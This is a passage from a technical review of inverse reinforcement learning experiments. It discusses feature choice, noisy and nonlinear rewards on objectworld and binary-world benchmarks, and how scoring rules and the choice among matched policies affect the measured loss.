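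Another experiment compared three rules for choosing which features to teach, using 100 random 20 × 20 grids at γ = 0.9 and 70 random features to choose from. The greedy rule did significantly better than choosing features at random. The third rule, which simulated the learner with each candidate feature and kept the one that gave the best performance, did slightly better than the greedy rule.

Gaining that small advantage takes a lot of computation. Teaching ten features this way requires 70 + 69 + … + 61 = 655 simulated rounds of learning. The teacher must also know which algorithm the learner uses, since another algorithm could match the same totals with a policy of very different value. The greedy rule needs only the true weights and the directions that the learner cannot see.

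### Transformed, noisy and redundant features

Neu and Szepesvári, in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, ran experiments with altered features. They used 10 × 10 grids, five random features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps by an optimal expert. In one condition they replaced the features with linear combinations of them, which left the true reward in the span. In another they added random noise of up to half a feature's largest value, which in general puts the reward outside the span.

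One paper compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin loop with several versions of its own method, which adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. The error is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

| Features | Mean error, max-margin loop | Mean error, natural-gradient method |
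|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Linearly transformed | 0.070 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.247 | 0.016 |

If both policies are deterministic, each state where they disagree adds twice its share of visits to the error. The loop's errors then mean that it chose a different action from the expert in about 2, 4 and 12 per cent of the expert's visits. The standard deviation in the noisy condition was 0.30, larger than the mean, so the results varied greatly from run to run. The figures also make the loop look better than it is, as Neu and Szepesvári acknowledge, because they scored the best policy it found in 100 rounds.

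The loop and the natural-gradient method had the same noisy features, yet the natural-gradient method's policy differed from the expert's in under 1 per cent of visits. So the noisy features could still express a reward whose best policy was close to the expert's. The loop did worse because it used only the feature totals, not the expert's actions.

These errors measure disagreement between actions, not lost value. Choosing a different action loses no value where the two actions are equally good, but could lose almost all of it at a fork between two roads. The fivefold rise in error from 0.047 to 0.247 shows that feature matching is sensitive to noisy features, but it can't be converted into a loss in policy value.

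Redundant features seem to do much less harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies a different method that also estimates a reward from behaviour, in a problem with continuous states. The score was −131.8 ± 1.6 with two unnecessary features in the reward model and −130.9 ± 1.0 with five, a difference within the variation between runs. The paper also tests the opposite mistake, where the true reward contains products of state variables but the model has only their squares.

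### Rewards that depend on combinations

In the largest group of relevant experiments, the features contain all the information the learner needs, but the true reward is a nonlinear function of them. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, introduced the usual benchmark, objectworld, in 2011. Coloured objects are scattered over a 32 × 32 grid, and the features describe the distance to the nearest object of each colour. The reward depends on only two colours, say red and blue. It is positive within three cells of a red object and two of a blue one, negative within three cells of a red object but not within two of a blue one, and zero elsewhere.

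The linear baseline is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt. It uses the most random distribution over runs that matches the expert's feature totals. Under this distribution, each run's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward w·φ, and training adjusts w until the totals agree.

In objectworld, the true reward is 1 near both red and blue, −1 near only red, and 0 elsewhere. Being near red thus raises the reward when blue is also near and lowers it otherwise. No sum of a "near red" term and a "near blue" term can rank the cells correctly, because in a sum, being near red changes the reward by the same amount in both cases. The sum with the smallest maximum error gives 0.5 near blue and −0.5 elsewhere, which ignores red and is wrong by 0.5 in every cell. It gives the same reward for staying near only blue as for staying near both, though the true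 rewards are 0 and 1 per step. The resulting loss in policy value can approach 1/(1−γ), the maximum the error bound allows.

Levine and colleagues compared MaxEnt with a method that fits a nonlinear reward using Gaussian processes, a flexible form of regression. With 16 or more demonstrations, the nonlinear method lost essentially no value compared with using the true reward. MaxEnt improved with more demonstrations but still lost some value. Both methods had the same features and demonstrations, so missing information cannot explain the gap, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the linear form of MaxEnt's reward. They also ran Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and MWAL, which did worse than MaxEnt.

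They say they chose the tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that they would expect MaxEnt to do about as well as their own method if good linear features were available. In their highway task, the driver should go as fast as possible but slow down near police cars, so the reward depends on speed and distance together. With features that recorded distances in discrete steps, the nonlinear method was only modestly better on the roads used for training but much better on new roads.

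*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tested MWAL and MaxEnt on objectworld with 64 demonstrations and found that neither could capture the reward's structure. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found the same for MaxEnt, while a neural-network reward did much better. Jin and colleagues also used a harder benchmark, binary world, where every cell is red or blue. A state's reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3×3 block centred on it are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colours of those nine cells.

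Here a linear reward is almost useless. If every pattern of colours occurs, the best linear fit is 0.9 − 0.2 × (number of blue cells), which is wrong by up to 0.9. This is barely better than a reward of zero everywhere, which is wrong by up to 1. The fitted reward is also highest where all nine cells are red, although the true reward there is 0.

In the most recent comparison, published in October 2026 as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues ran linear MaxEnt, a neural network and their own models on 32 × 32 objectworlds with 50 objects, repeating each condition 16 times. Their models make the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a learned point. The versions that measure this distance in hyperbolic (curved) space lost less value than the linear and neural-network rewards, both on the training grids and on four new ones. These versions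 use one parameter per feature, as a linear reward does, so a nonlinear reward need not have more parameters than a linear one.

Rusu and colleagues also fitted their models to people walking through a museum gallery. The best hyperbolic model predicted the paths most accurately, and it implied that exhibits affect visitors in combination. This is only weak evidence that real rewards are nonlinear in such features, because the test set had four paths and the neural network, which could also have represented combinations, showed none for the pair of exhibits they examined. As in Abbeel and Ng's driving study, there was no true reward, so the experiment measured errors in position rather than lost value.

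### What the benchmark score leaves out

The objectworld experiments measure the expected value difference, which is the true value of the expert's intended policy minus the true value of the best deterministic policy for the learned reward. This differs from the policy loss in the feature-matching guarantees, which apply to a policy with the same feature totals as the expert's. The best policy for the learned reward may have quite different totals.

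Rusu and colleagues also scored the randomised policy that goes with each learned reward. For linear MaxEnt, that policy matches the expert's feature totals on the training grid once the fit converges. The hyperbolic models still scored better, so the linear method's disadvantage is not due only to the scoring rule. On new grids, neither kind of policy has totals to match, and the results there measure how well the learned reward generalises.

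### What averages over random rewards can show

Average results cannot determine whether a worst-case bound is tight. The two-road example already shows that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound, and small losses on random grids do not contradict this, however many there are. Results on random grids do estimate how often large losses occur in problems drawn the same way.

The precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs. Five independent runs have a 5 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs 45 per cent of the time. Haug and colleagues had five runs for each number of dimensions at each discount factor, so the plots give little information about any one number of dimensions. All 500 runs at one discount factor have the same 5 per cent chance of missing an outcome that occurs 0.6 per cent of the time, but this applies only to that particular mixture of views.

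The average loss also depends on how the expert's choices relate to the hidden part of the reward. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two roads is quiet, the expert always takes road A and the learner always takes road B. At γ = 0.99 the learner is equally likely to lose or gain 19.8, so its average loss is zero. If the expert instead always takes the quiet road, the same learner loses 9.9 on average. An experiment with random rewards and an expert who ignored the hidden features would therefore make misfit look harmless, however large it was.

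Random views may also differ from real feature lists. A random mixture contains a little information about all 100 blocks, whereas a designer is more likely to omit one quantity entirely, perhaps because it is hard to measure. If that quantity matters a lot, the average loss over random mixtures is a poor estimate of the loss from omitting it.

### How the choice among matched policies changes the result

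Even when the problem and features are fixed, the measured loss depends on which policy the experimenter evaluates. The examples of the two roads at γ = 0.99 and the corridor at γ = 0.9 show how much the loss varies.

| Policy scored | Loss on the two roads | Loss in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Best matched policy | 0 | 0 |
| MaxEnt's randomised policy | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Mixture from the Abbeel-Ng loop | 0 to 19.8 | 4.8 to 7.6 |
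| Best policy for MaxEnt's learned weights | 0 or 19.8 | 4.9 or 7.5 |
| Worst matched policy | 19.8 | 12.4 |

MaxEnt gives equal probability to options with the same features, so it takes each road half the time and favours neither end of the corridor. This prevents both the worst and the best outcome in each problem. The loop's result on the two roads depends on its starting policy, and the corridor figures in that row are for a start near the middle cell. The fourth row corresponds to the expected value difference. Its result depends on how the planner breaks ties, and in the corridor the scored policy no longer matches the expert's total.

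Some researchers also choose the policy using information that the learner lacks. In their gridworld tests, Abbeel and Ng reported the value of the best policy in the collection, which can be identified only with the true reward. This does little harm when the reward is realizable, because the collection is already guaranteed to contain a policy within δ of the expert, but it could hide most of the loss when the reward is outside the span of the features.

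An experimenter who knows the true reward can avoid the problem by solving the worst-case linear program twice, once for the lowest policy value and once for the highest, and reporting both. For a grid like Haug and colleagues', with 400 states and four actions, the program has only 1,600 unknowns. The two values would show how much of a measured loss comes from the features and how much from the choice of policy.
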